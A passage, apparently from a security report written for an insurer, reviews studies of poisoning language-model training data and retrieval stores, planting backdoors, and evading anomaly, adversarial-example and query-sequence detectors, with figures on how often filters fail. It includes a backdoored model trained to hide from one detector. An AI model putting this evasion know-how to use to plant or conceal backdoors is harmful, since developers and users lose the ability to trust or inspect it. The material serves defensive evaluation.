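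The poisoned models were 82.7% accurate on ordinary test alerts, up from about 18% before fine-tuning, so a security team that checked only this figure would have seen a large improvement. However, the alerts were synthetic and very simple. One of the two models also misjudged 71% of that user's alerts after fine-tuning on clean data, so the poison accounts for only part of that model's failure.

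### How few documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data.

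With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the amount of training data gives the poisoned share:

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
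| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet backdooring it took no more poisoned documents. One hundred weren't enough for a model of any size. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of the model's output and counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

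They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and with a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

Souly and colleagues measured how little poisoned text is enough to plant a backdoor, but they left data filtering to future work and didn't test whether a filter would find the text. Their poisoned documents contained long runs of gibberish, which a perplexity filter should catch best. A backdoor that made a model give subtly bad advice would need a different kind of document, and the experiment didn't test how easily a filter could detect those. They also didn't check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, although further training on clean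 text did gradually weaken the German one.

If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model's training set would hold about 155 million of them. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% would remove about 1.5 million harmless documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones. A developer could probably do without the harmless documents, but nobody could read everything the filter removed to find out whether an attack had taken place.

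The filter also has to catch most of the poisoned documents. Removing 60% of the 250 would leave 100, too few for the attack to work in these experiments. If the attacker had planted 2,500, a filter that caught 90% would still leave about 250. An imperfect filter therefore forces an attacker to plant more documents but doesn't rule out an attack, and how much that helps depends on how hard it is to get each document into the training set.

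In its account of the study, Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. It also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The defender benefits only if inspection can find the poison, which Draganov and colleagues tested under conditions that were in some ways extremely favourable to the defender.

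### Poison without suspicious content

The Phantom Transfer attack uses fine-tuning examples that look like short, correct answers to everyday requests. One gives the capital of Spain, and another lists things to take camping. A model fine-tuned on thousands of these becomes more concise, as the developer intended, but its answers also start to favor a target that the attacker chose. The examples don't openly refer to the target.

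Draganov and colleagues used four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. They asked each fine-tuned model 50 versions of "name your favourite" and counted how often it named the target. Models fine-tuned on clean data almost never named the target.

The main experiment compared six treatments of the poisoned data. The control removed 10% of the examples at random. Two treatments used word counts and two used a language-model judge, with one version of each for a defender who didn't know the attack and one for a defender who knew it fully. The sixth used another language model to paraphrase every answer.

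The uninformed defender suspected poisoning but knew neither the method nor the target. This defender compared word counts with those in an ordinary public dataset. The uninformed judge looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples, then removed whatever matched them.

The informed defender had information that no real company could expect to have. It compared word counts with those in a clean version of the same dataset. The judge received a description of the attack, its target and the model that wrote the poison, along with examples of text that openly favoured the target.

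The table shows the share of poisoned examples each filter flagged, and how often GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, named the target after fine-tuning on what remained. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Word counts flagged, uninformed / informed | Judge flagged, uninformed / informed | Target named after random removal | After informed judge | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 4.1 / 4.4 | 0.3 / 1.4 | 64 | 66 | 44 |
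| Ronald Reagan | 4.3 / 4.4 | 0.1 / 2.3 | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 4.2 / 4.3 | 1.1 / 2.8 | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.1 / 5.4 | 1.2 / 5.8 | 50 | 56 | 44 |

No filter flagged more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The uninformed word-count filters also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, so they did little better than guessing. The uninformed judge did worse, flagging 7.8% of the clean dataset and at most 1.2% of the poisoned datasets. Full knowledge of the attack hardly helped, because most examples contained nothing that would reveal it to a judge.

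Rewriting had the largest effect. Some of the reductions were substantial, although Draganov and colleagues describe them as marginal. On GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, rewriting cut the Reagan attack from 78% to 24% and the Catholicism attack from 66% to 32%. It failed against the United Kingdom attack, which rose from 36% to 52%. Differences of a few points mean little with only 50 questions per model. Even 24% is far above what a clean model would show.

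Five other defences did no better overall. Four, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, worked on embeddings, and after each one GPT-4.1 mini still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time. The fifth, a classifier trained on examples of the poison, stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the model still named the target 34% to 56% of the time in the other three attacks. On single examples, the classifier chose the right one of five categories only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

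The embedding methods were at a disadvantage because they look for a minority that differs from the rest of the collection, and by default every example in these datasets was poisoned. A poisoned minority might have been easier to find, but it would also have been less effective, because the attack's strength depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that only the number of poisoned examples mattered for their backdoors.

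For the insurer, this means Phantom Transfer is mainly a threat from whoever supplies the fine-tuning dataset. A stranger who slipped in a few letters would have much less influence. A backdoored version also needed a large share of poisoned examples. With half of a 50,000-example dataset poisoned, the models learned to favour Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor rewriting prevented this.

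Testing the model after training caught some of what the filters missed. When Draganov and colleagues asked one model directly about its preferences, a judge flagged a problem in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questions were considerably less effective at detecting the backdoored version. The researchers didn't test whether people reading the dataset would notice a pattern.

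### Records contributed by the public

The insurer might also fine-tune its assistant on its conversations with customers. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied an attacker who contributes training records to make the fine-tuned model leak other people's contributions. The attacker chooses records by topic, and all of them look like ordinary material for the task, which was mostly mathematics in the experiments.

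Even fine-tuning on clean data caused some leakage. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, reproduced 2.38% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word. With 50 poisoned records in the training set, the share rose to 8.84%.

To test filters, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 clean ones. They used three outlier models: CVDD, DATE and the Simplified Isolation Kernel, which converts embeddings into another form before looking for outliers. They applied each model to the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together, using a threshold that flagged 2% of the texts. A language-model judge also rated each complete record for relevance, safety and privacy.

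Five of the ten configurations found no poisoned records (this count is from the paper's table, though its text uses the word "most"). The best was CVDD on the responses, which caught 38.8% of the poisoned records, and about 37% of its alarms were correct. Flagging 2% of the texts at random would have caught about 2% of the poisoned records, so CVDD detected a real difference. But it would leave about 60 poisoned records in the training set, more than the 50 that had raised Qwen's leakage to 8.84%.

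The judge caught only 4.1% of the poisoned records. Fewer than 2% of the records it flagged were poisoned, slightly worse than picking records at random. This is unsurprising, since each poisoned record was a relevant and harmless exchange about mathematics. The harm came from what the records taught the model in combination, which a judge couldn't detect by reading them one at a time.

DATE appeared to catch 40% of the poisoned records when it examined only the instructions. That figure probably represents two texts out of five, because the poisoned records repeated a handful of instructions and the researchers removed duplicates before running the outlier models. Counting repeated instructions could have flagged these records for review, but the researchers didn't test that method.

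### False documents in a retrieval store

Poisoning a retrieval store requires no training. A single document can be enough if the search software fetches it and the language model bases its answer on it. Qian added one false document for each of 3,452 questions to a store of 361,000 passages. The false document appeared among the top ten results for 84.6% of the questions. In 57.5% of cases, the output of the language model (Llama 2, from 2023) supported the false answer.

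These documents contain false claims in fluent prose and no instructions to the model, so filters for hidden instructions are of little use against them. Qian compared four detectors on the new attack and on three earlier ones. Zhong and colleagues designed the earliest attack without regard to fluency, while GASLITE was designed to keep the text readable. The table gives detection rates in per cent.

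| | Zhong and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity of the false documents | 847 | 413 | 39 | 32 |
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2 | 78.6 | 12.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 89.3 | 71.4 | 24.6 | 14.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4 | 58.9 | 38.4 | 31.6 |
| Trained detector (RAGuard-style) | 67.8 | 52.3 | 41.7 | 34.2 |

The perplexity filter went from the best detector to the worst as the false documents became more fluent. Its 8.7% detection rate is less than twice its false-alarm rate, which its threshold implies is just under 5%. Qian reports no false-alarm rates for the other three detectors, so their detection rates are hard to interpret.

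The last two detectors performed better, but the comparison favours them because SilentRetrieval tries to keep perplexity low and doesn't try to evade the other detectors. The trained detector is a classifier trained only on examples of Zhong and colleagues' attack, and its detection rate halved on the newest attack. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might be a better judge.

People also found the SilentRetrieval documents hard to spot. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 150 documents of each kind. They flagged 14.7% of the SilentRetrieval documents, 7.3% of the harmless ones, and 83.3% of those from Zhong and colleagues' attack. The difference between the first two rates could be due to chance.

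Qian got better results from defences that limit a false document's influence without trying to identify it. One is hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching. Another is a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each passage together and reorders the results. A third, passage isolation, has the language model answer the question separately from each passage and then takes a majority vote of the answers.

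Hybrid search and a reranker together cut the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 41.5%. Passage isolation alone, with five passages, cut it to 38.2%. Using all three cut it to 25.6%, but the system took about six times as long to respond. With ten passages, the rate fell to 21.3%, but responses took eleven times as long as they originally did.

These figures measure how often the attack still succeeds, so they can't be compared directly with detection rates. Detection rates can be roughly converted into attack success rates if the documents a detector catches are as likely to fool the model as the ones it misses. On that assumption, the attack would still succeed about 52% of the time with the perplexity filter and about 38% with the trained detector. The combined defences would then beat every detector in the table, but passage isolation alone would do no better than the trained detector.

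Majority voting also requires several passages to contain the right answer. This is common in an encyclopaedia, but the insurer may have only one document that states the excess on a particular policy. If the true answer appears in only one passage out of five, it can't win a majority, just as a false answer that appears once can't.

An attacker who knew about the reranker and adapted to it raised the attack's success rate from 46.8% to 51.2%. Adapting raised the rate from 41.5% to 44.1% against the reranker and hybrid search together. Qian didn't test an attacker who adapted to passage isolation, so the 25.6% and 21.3% apply only to an attack that wasn't adapted to the full combination.

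## Detecting altered inputs to a trained classifier

Even a classifier trained on clean photographs can misclassify an adversarial example. If poisoned training data got past the filters, the classifier may also contain a backdoor that a claimant who knows the trigger could use. A detector at this stage checks each photograph as it arrives. It has to return a result quickly, and it usually has no batch of similar attacks to compare the photograph with.

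### Distance from the predicted class

One design again uses distance from the class centre, with each class's average computed from clean photographs. The classifier labels a new photograph, and the detector measures how far the photograph's representation lies from the average for that label. This is usually the Mahalanobis distance, calculated with the same formula as for documents. Here *r* is the new photograph's representation, *m* is the average for the class that the classifier chose, and *S* is the covariance matrix of the clean representations around their class averages. The detector raises an alarm if the distance is above a threshold, which engineers might set so that 5% of clean photographs exceed it.

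The covariance matrix makes the detector sensitive to unusual combinations of values. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, that tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A photograph that is 1 above average on both has a distance of about 1.0. One that is 1 above average on the first and 1 below on the second has a distance of about 4.5, although neither number is unusual by itself. The diagonal version of the detector, which takes less computation, ignores correlations and gives both photographs a distance of about 1.4.

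The method should catch an altered photograph of a scratched door that the classifier labels "broken windscreen" if its representation still differs from those of real broken windscreens. An attack that pushes the representation just across the boundary between two classes may leave it far from the average of either class. A stronger push can bring it close to the new class's average, where this detector would not flag it.

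### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the input. The software makes a copy of the photograph with fewer colour levels or a slight blur, then runs the classifier on both versions. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of class *i* for the original and *q*ᵢ the probability for the copy, the score is

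Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

The score runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2. If the classifier gives the original a 95% chance of being a scratch and a 5% chance of being a dent, and gives the simplified copy 20% and 80%, the score is 1.5. A score above the threshold raises an alarm. Engineers can also try several kinds of simplification and use the largest score.

Blurring removes the fine detail that many adversarial examples depend on, but a large dent is still recognizable in a blurred picture. A hairline crack might not be, so the insurer could expect false alarms on that kind of damage. The classifier also has to run again on each simplified copy.

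### Reconstruction error

The autoencoder that AutoDetect used on training pictures can also check incoming ones. The detector rebuilds each new picture, computes the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

Adversarial changes to pixels may be too small to detect from an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Tests commonly limit the attacker to changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the squared change is at most 64. If the autoencoder's reconstructions are typically off by 10, their ordinary squared error is about 100 and varies between photographs. Engineers can instead train the autoencoder to reconstruct the classifier's representation of the image, where the attack has to make enough difference to change the label.

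### STRIP

STRIP tests for backdoors by blending the incoming photograph with each of a set of clean ones and running the classifier on every blend. An ordinary photograph of a dent should produce varied and uncertain predictions when mixed with pictures of windscreens and bumpers, but a strong trigger can keep forcing the same prediction whatever the other picture is.

The detector measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, averaged over the blends. With ten classes, entropy runs from 0 when the classifier assigns all the probability to one class to about 3.3 when it assigns every class equal probability. The alarm goes off when the average is below the threshold. Feature squeezing does nearly the reverse, flagging an input when its prediction changes. An adversarial example whose effect disappears in the blends would not trigger STRIP's alarm, so an insurer worried about both attacks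 would need more than one detector.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared STRIP with six other existing defences on 25 combinations of backdoor attack and image collection. They used a score called the defence effectiveness rating:

(fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, while one that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% but also lowers ordinary accuracy from 93% to 88% scores 0.925. When a detector rejects a harmless picture, that counts as an error.

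STRIP had the best average score of the seven detectors, 0.83. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.98 against one attack but 0.50 against WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture instead of adding a pattern. STRIP blends each input with other images, which probably destroys such a subtle trigger. The attacks came from a standard benchmark, and the researchers didn't adapt them to any of the detectors. They also set each detector's threshold after the fact to maximize its score, which a company that has never seen the attack can't do.

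### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

All these detectors score the same picture that the classifier labels. Even a tiny colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and an attacker who controls the file can change any of them. If the attacker also has full knowledge of the classifier and the detector, they can search directly for a picture that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

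A simplified case shows how much more an attacker must alter a picture to change its label without changing the detector's score. Suppose the classifier's output and the detector's score both change in direct proportion to changes in the picture. Each then has one direction of change that raises it fastest. If the angle between those directions is θ, changing the label while keeping the detector's score the same takes a change 1/sin θ times as large as changing the label alone. At 90° the required change is no larger, at 30° it is twice as large, and at 10° it is nearly six times as large. A good detector therefore has to react to the changes that alter the label. A later proof links building such a detector to building a classifier that resists attack.

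In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, taken from seven papers, on handwritten digits from MNIST and pictures from CIFAR-10. They began with attackers who didn't know about the detector but used a stronger attack than most of the designers had tried. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported. One, a network attached to the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of simpler attacks but caught 81% of the stronger ones, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

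Some detectors relied on accidental features of the data. One found a clear statistical difference between clean and altered MNIST digits, which came from the images' black borders. The border pixels of clean digits are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had made them slightly brighter. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, there was no detectable difference.

Kernel density estimation, which is similar to the distance method, scores how close a picture's representation is to those of training pictures in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original pictures, even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade the detector.

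Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for each of ten detectors and defeated them all. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Two of the ten relied on a network trained to recognise adversarial examples, and both caught about 98% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Attackers who did know fooled them every time, with changes only about 10% larger than they needed to fool the classifier alone.

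Feature squeezing looks for altered pictures by comparing the classifier's output on the original picture with its output on a simplified copy. A related method blurs every picture before classifying it. In one test, blurring undid 80% of the adversarial examples from attackers who didn't know about the defense, but attackers who knew about it succeeded without making larger changes to the pictures. Feature squeezing is somewhat harder to beat because the attacker has to fool the classifier on both the original and the simplified picture, and the blurring test didn't include that comparison.

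Randomness helped detection the most. One detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the runs disagreed. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about it. Attackers who knew about it still succeeded 98% of the time, but they needed changes about five times as large, though still invisible to people.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret made little difference. In one test, the attacker trained a substitute on separate data, altered pictures to fool it, and used the same pictures against the real system. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 4% larger than those needed against a classifier with no detector. This attacker knew the detector's design and had plenty of similar training data, advantages that someone attacking a commercial product may lack.

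These are old results on very small pictures, and they don't prove that every later detector must fail.

### Training a detector on attacks against itself

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a detector on attacks designed to evade it. They left the original classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it, the verifier, to give altered pictures their original labels. Throughout training, software generated new pictures that fooled the classifier and were difficult for the current verifier.

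The software also made these pictures resemble the target class inside the classifier. To do this it used activation signatures, records of the internal activity that best distinguishes real members of a class from adversarial imitations. The finished detector doesn't need the signatures. It takes a photograph, runs both networks and computes

score = 1 − (verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

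It raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold for that label. The researchers set each threshold using clean pictures, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

The attackers in these tests knew everything about the classifier and the verifier and optimised every attack against both. For each evaluation, the researchers kept 1,000 pictures that fooled the classifier and counted how many also got past the detector. They also attacked a diagonal Mahalanobis detector in the same way. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (another collection of everyday objects). In the first three columns of results, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. In the last, the limit applied to the total change, so the attacker could change some pixels much more than others.

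| Dataset | Verifier's detection rate at 1% false alarms | Got past verifier at about 5% false alarms | Got past Mahalanobis detector | Got past verifier, limit on total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5 | 57.2 | 100.0 | 95.6 |
| SVHN | 24.8 | 56.9 | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | 29.0 | 51.3 | 99.7 | 37.6 |

The Mahalanobis detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.0055, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. It scored almost every adversarial example as more normal than almost every clean image, because the attackers had optimised the examples to score that way.

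The verifier did much better, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.81 under the first limit. It did about equally well against two attack methods that it wasn't trained on but that obeyed the same limit. Even so, it missed more than half of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and more than two-thirds at 1%. At those rates, an attacker whose picture is caught can try another, unless the system watches for repeated attempts. When the limit applied to the total change, the verifier gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

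Most of the benefit came from training against informed attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that part of the training in one CIFAR-10 comparison, 99.8% of the attacks got through. Removing the signatures improved detection, raising the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.79 to 0.83, but made the verifier less accurate on clean pictures.

These figures are a fair estimate of the verifier's worst-case performance against the attacks tested. Detectors with far higher reported figures have usually undergone much weaker tests.

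### Comparing reactions to changes in the model

Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose a detector based on mechanistic anomaly detection, the study of how to recognise when a model has reached its answer in an unusual way. A model might label both an aeroplane picture and a picture with a backdoor trigger "aeroplane", but the first label depends on the parts of the network that respond to wings and the second on parts that respond to the trigger. Small changes to the network's parameters should therefore affect the two predictions differently.

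The detector takes the input, the model and a set of trusted examples. It makes up to 2,000 versions of the model, each with slightly altered parameters, and runs them all on the input and the trusted examples. For each run it records the loss, which here measures how far the altered model's prediction is from the original model's. It then computes the correlation between the input's losses and those of each trusted example, and flags the input if the average correlation is low.

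A backdoor that relied on the same parameters as ordinary predictions would tend to disturb those predictions, and routine tests might reveal it. A backdoor that escapes those tests therefore probably relies on other parameters, which is a reason to expect it to stand out. The researchers checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to analyse fully, and found that the backdoor did depend more on parameter changes that hardly affect clean predictions. Their theory predicts detection only if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and in this network it was 1.15, a fairly narrow margin.

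For image backdoors in models trained on 5% poisoned data, the method's best version for checking inputs one at a time had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP. With 0.1% poisoned data, the new method scored 0.63 and the best older defence scored 0.59, neither far above the 0.5 for doing nothing.

On adversarial examples for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUC depended on the attack:

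| Attack | How it works | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Many small steps, using full knowledge of the classifier | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack | A standard set of strong attacks | 0.972 |
| Square | Queries the classifier without knowing its parameters | 0.888 |
| FGSM | One step, using full knowledge of the classifier | 0.880 |

These results come from a version that examines all the test inputs together, so it can also use similarities among the attacks. An insurer checking one photograph at a time couldn't count on the same performance. None of the four attacks was designed to evade the detector. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed PGD, one of the four, at the Mahalanobis detector, it evaded detection at least 97% of the time, so a high AUC against ordinary PGD is weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who knows about it.

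The researchers also tested language models with backdoors that made them give a hostile reply. A fixed tag triggered the simple backdoor, and a user biography describing a software engineer triggered the contextual one. They trained a third model, which had the simple trigger, to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. The table compares the new method's AUC with those of three detectors that examine representations. The autoencoder in these tests rebuilt representations, and TED is the layer-tracking method that earlier found poisoned images.

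| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder | TED | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Hidden from Mahalanobis | Gemma 2 | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row is the only one in which the attacker knew about any detector, and that attacker was evading the Mahalanobis detector. It shows that a backdoor hidden from one kind of detector can still be obvious to another, which is a good reason to combine them. No row tests the new method against someone who trained a model to evade it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call the method invariant to the hiding technique, but this is true only of the version they tested.

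The method also needs the model's parameters, so an outside vendor couldn't run it on a model available only through a web service. Checking an image took about 0.12 seconds on a powerful processor. Checking a text took 12 seconds with Gemma and 26 with Llama, while the older detectors took about 0.1 seconds with Gemma. The researchers suggest running a fast detector first and using theirs only on suspicious inputs. On one backdoor, a trusted set of 50 examples was enough for an AUC of 0.988. But when 5% of a larger trusted set contained the same trigger, the AUC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

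### Reading power consumption

A device's power consumption changes slightly with the calculations it performs. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses this to detect adversarial examples on microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips inside cameras and household devices. The detector needs no access to the model's parameters, but someone must attach a resistor to the chip's power supply and measure the voltage across it.

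Before deployment, the owner records the power consumption for about 100 ordinary inputs of each class. One recording becomes the template for the class, and its correlations with the others show how much ordinary recordings vary. When a new input arrives, the detector records the power used by the model's last layer, filters out noise and computes the correlation with the template for the predicted class. A statistical test then gives the probability that an ordinary input would deviate at least that much. The detector raises an alarm if the probability is below 1 in 100,000.

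The tests covered three small models, for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and spoken keywords, on two types of chip. Across 318,400 inputs, the detector missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. Checking an input on the chip added about 1.6 milliseconds to the model's running time of one millisecond.

Paul and Zuzak report no false alarms, but this is hard to interpret because they don't give the number of harmless inputs. Their printed formula divides an input's deviation by the standard error of the ordinary average, which for 100 recordings is only a tenth of the spread between single recordings. A detector using the formula as printed would flag more than half of all harmless inputs, so the software presumably used a different scale.

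The attackers in the main tests used standard methods and ignored the detector. In another test, the attacker knew the detector's design and threshold and weakened the alteration until the alarm stopped. By then, the input no longer fooled the classifier in any of the trials. But this attacker only adjusted the strength of a standard attack and didn't search for alterations that would produce an ordinary power signal. The ten detectors of 2017 failed against attackers who ran that kind of search.

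The search might be harder here because an attacker without physical access to the chip can't measure its power consumption directly and would have to estimate it, perhaps by buying the same device. But the power signal still depends on the input, so an attacker could still try to shape it, and the near-perfect figures apply to attackers who don't try. The method would also be hard to use on a shared cloud server, where the insurer can't attach a resistor and many other calculations run at once.

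### Digital files and physical objects

All of these tests used altered digital files, in which the attacker can set the exact value of every pixel. Someone who puts a sticker on a car or a road sign, as Eykholt and colleagues did, has much less control. The sticker covers only part of the scene, and its appearance changes with the light, distance and camera. An attacker can't easily tune it to stay just below a detector's threshold, because the detector's score will differ from one photograph to the next.

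People are used to seeing stickers on cars, so an attacker can use a visible one and make a much larger change than these tests allow. A sticker that still works when photographed in different conditions would probably also survive a slight blur. Feature squeezing would then produce the same wrong prediction before and after the blur and raise no alarm. STRIP might do better if the sticker is strong enough to dominate the blends, and an autoencoder might find a concentrated patch of error, as AutoDetect did. These expectations are based on how the detectors work, and the digital tests can't confirm them.

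An insurer gives attackers more control by accepting uploaded files than by requiring claimants to take photographs in its own app, which would send them directly from the camera. A determined claimant could still tamper with the app or photograph an altered picture on a screen, but photographing a screen would bring back the lighting and camera effects that make precise alterations difficult.

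## Watching for suspicious sequences of queries

An attacker without access to the classifier's parameters has to learn from its answers. They submit a photograph, change it slightly, submit it again and use the difference between the answers to choose the next change. If the service returns only a label, each answer reveals very little, so the attacker may need to submit thousands of nearly identical pictures.

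Any one of these pictures may look harmless, but ordinary customers rarely send hundreds of versions of the same photograph. Stateful detection, a form of anomaly detection, keeps a record of earlier queries and looks for such series, using a threshold based on ordinary queries. The idea resembles network monitoring. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sells a form of query monitoring.

### Distance from an account's earlier queries

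Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed an early detector of this kind. It handles each new picture in five steps:

1. A small neural network encodes the picture as 256 numbers. Its training taught it to give similar numbers to a picture and to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy.
2. The detector stores the encoding under the account that sent the picture.
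3. It finds the 50 nearest encodings among that account's earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one.
4. It raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold.
5. The service cancels the account and clears its stored queries.

In symbols, with *E*(*x*) for the encoding of the new picture and *x*₁ to *x*₅₀ for its nearest predecessors, the score is

(1/50) Σ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*ⱼ)‖

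Here a low score is suspicious. The detector averages over 50 neighbours, so a claimant who photographs the same dent five times is unlikely to cause an alarm, but every new account also gets 50 unchecked queries.

Chen and colleagues tried two standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. One took an average of 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms, and the other took 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both set off about one alarm per 51 queries, the highest rate possible when the detector needs 50 stored queries to judge the next one. Both attacks still eventually succeeded every time, because the researchers assumed that the attacker would open a new account after each alarm and carry on. The detector therefore protects the classifier only if opening hundreds of accounts costs the attacker too much.

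Attackers who disguised their queries needed fewer. The most effective attack succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms on average. The same attack set off only 12 alarms when the detector used plain distances between pixels instead of encodings.

The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training pictures would cause an alarm if they arrived in random order. That rate is low for an adversarial-example detector, but a repair shop that sends 1,000 photographs a month would still face about one false alarm a month and lose its account each time. Real customers don't send pictures in random order, so a shop that photographs every stage of a long repair could easily have a higher false-alarm rate.

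### Fingerprints compared across accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts, so opening new accounts no longer helps an attacker. It makes this comparison practical by replacing the encoder with a fingerprint that a computer can look up almost instantly.

Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes. It then slides a window along these values, usually 20 or 50 at a time, and converts the contents of each window into a hash, a scrambled number that nobody can feasibly turn back into pixels. A small CIFAR-10 picture produces 3,053 hashes, of which Blacklight keeps 50. Two pictures that differ only slightly will share most of their 50 hashes. If a new picture shares more than 25 with any earlier one, the service rejects it. The hashes also depend on a secret random value, so an attacker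 who knows the design can't calculate a picture's hashes in advance.

In tests on four image collections, Blacklight detected all five types of attack every time, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. It usually needed two to seven queries to detect an attack, though one slower attack took 19 to 48. When the service rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

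Li and colleagues also ran the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. It flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and 78% to 100% of attackers who persisted after an alarm succeeded. The detector flagged so few queries largely because it clears an account's history after each alarm and then has to collect 50 more queries before it can flag another. This design would be reasonable if cancelling an account stopped the attacker, but the attacker can continue if new accounts are cheap.

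Blacklight's stricter rule needs only one match, so if a claimant uploads the same file twice, the service will reject the second copy. The false-alarm tests used standard picture collections, which don't reproduce these repeated uploads.

### How accounts and storage time change the picture

Suppose an attacker needs 1,200 similar photographs and sends 120 a day for ten days, divided equally among their accounts. A simplified detector raises an alarm when a photograph arrives and the store already holds 50 similar ones. The table shows the largest number of the attacker's photographs any one store would hold if the detector let them all through. Any figure above 50 means an alarm.

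| Storage window | One account | 4 accounts | 40 accounts | One store for all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 120 | 30 | 3 | 120 |
| 5 days | 600 | 150 | 15 | 600 |
| 10 days | 1,200 | 300 | 30 | 1,200 |

If the detector stores each account's queries separately and deletes them after a day, four accounts are enough to hide the attack. Keeping queries for longer exposes an attacker with four accounts, but not one with 40. If all accounts share one store, the number of accounts makes no difference, but the attacker can still avoid detection by slowing down. If the service empties the shared store every day, the attacker could send 50 photographs a day unnoticed, and the attack would take 24 days. If it empties the store every ten days, the attack would take about 240 days.

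Chen and colleagues calculated that if a service kept queries for 100 hours, their most effective attack would take over a year to complete undetected from a single account. An attacker with 97 accounts wouldn't have to wait. Storing the queries would cost at most 14 cents a month per user at 2019 prices. Li and colleagues estimated that an attack on the Blacklight detector would take about three years if Blacklight emptied its shared store daily and the attacker stopped after each rejection until the next reset.

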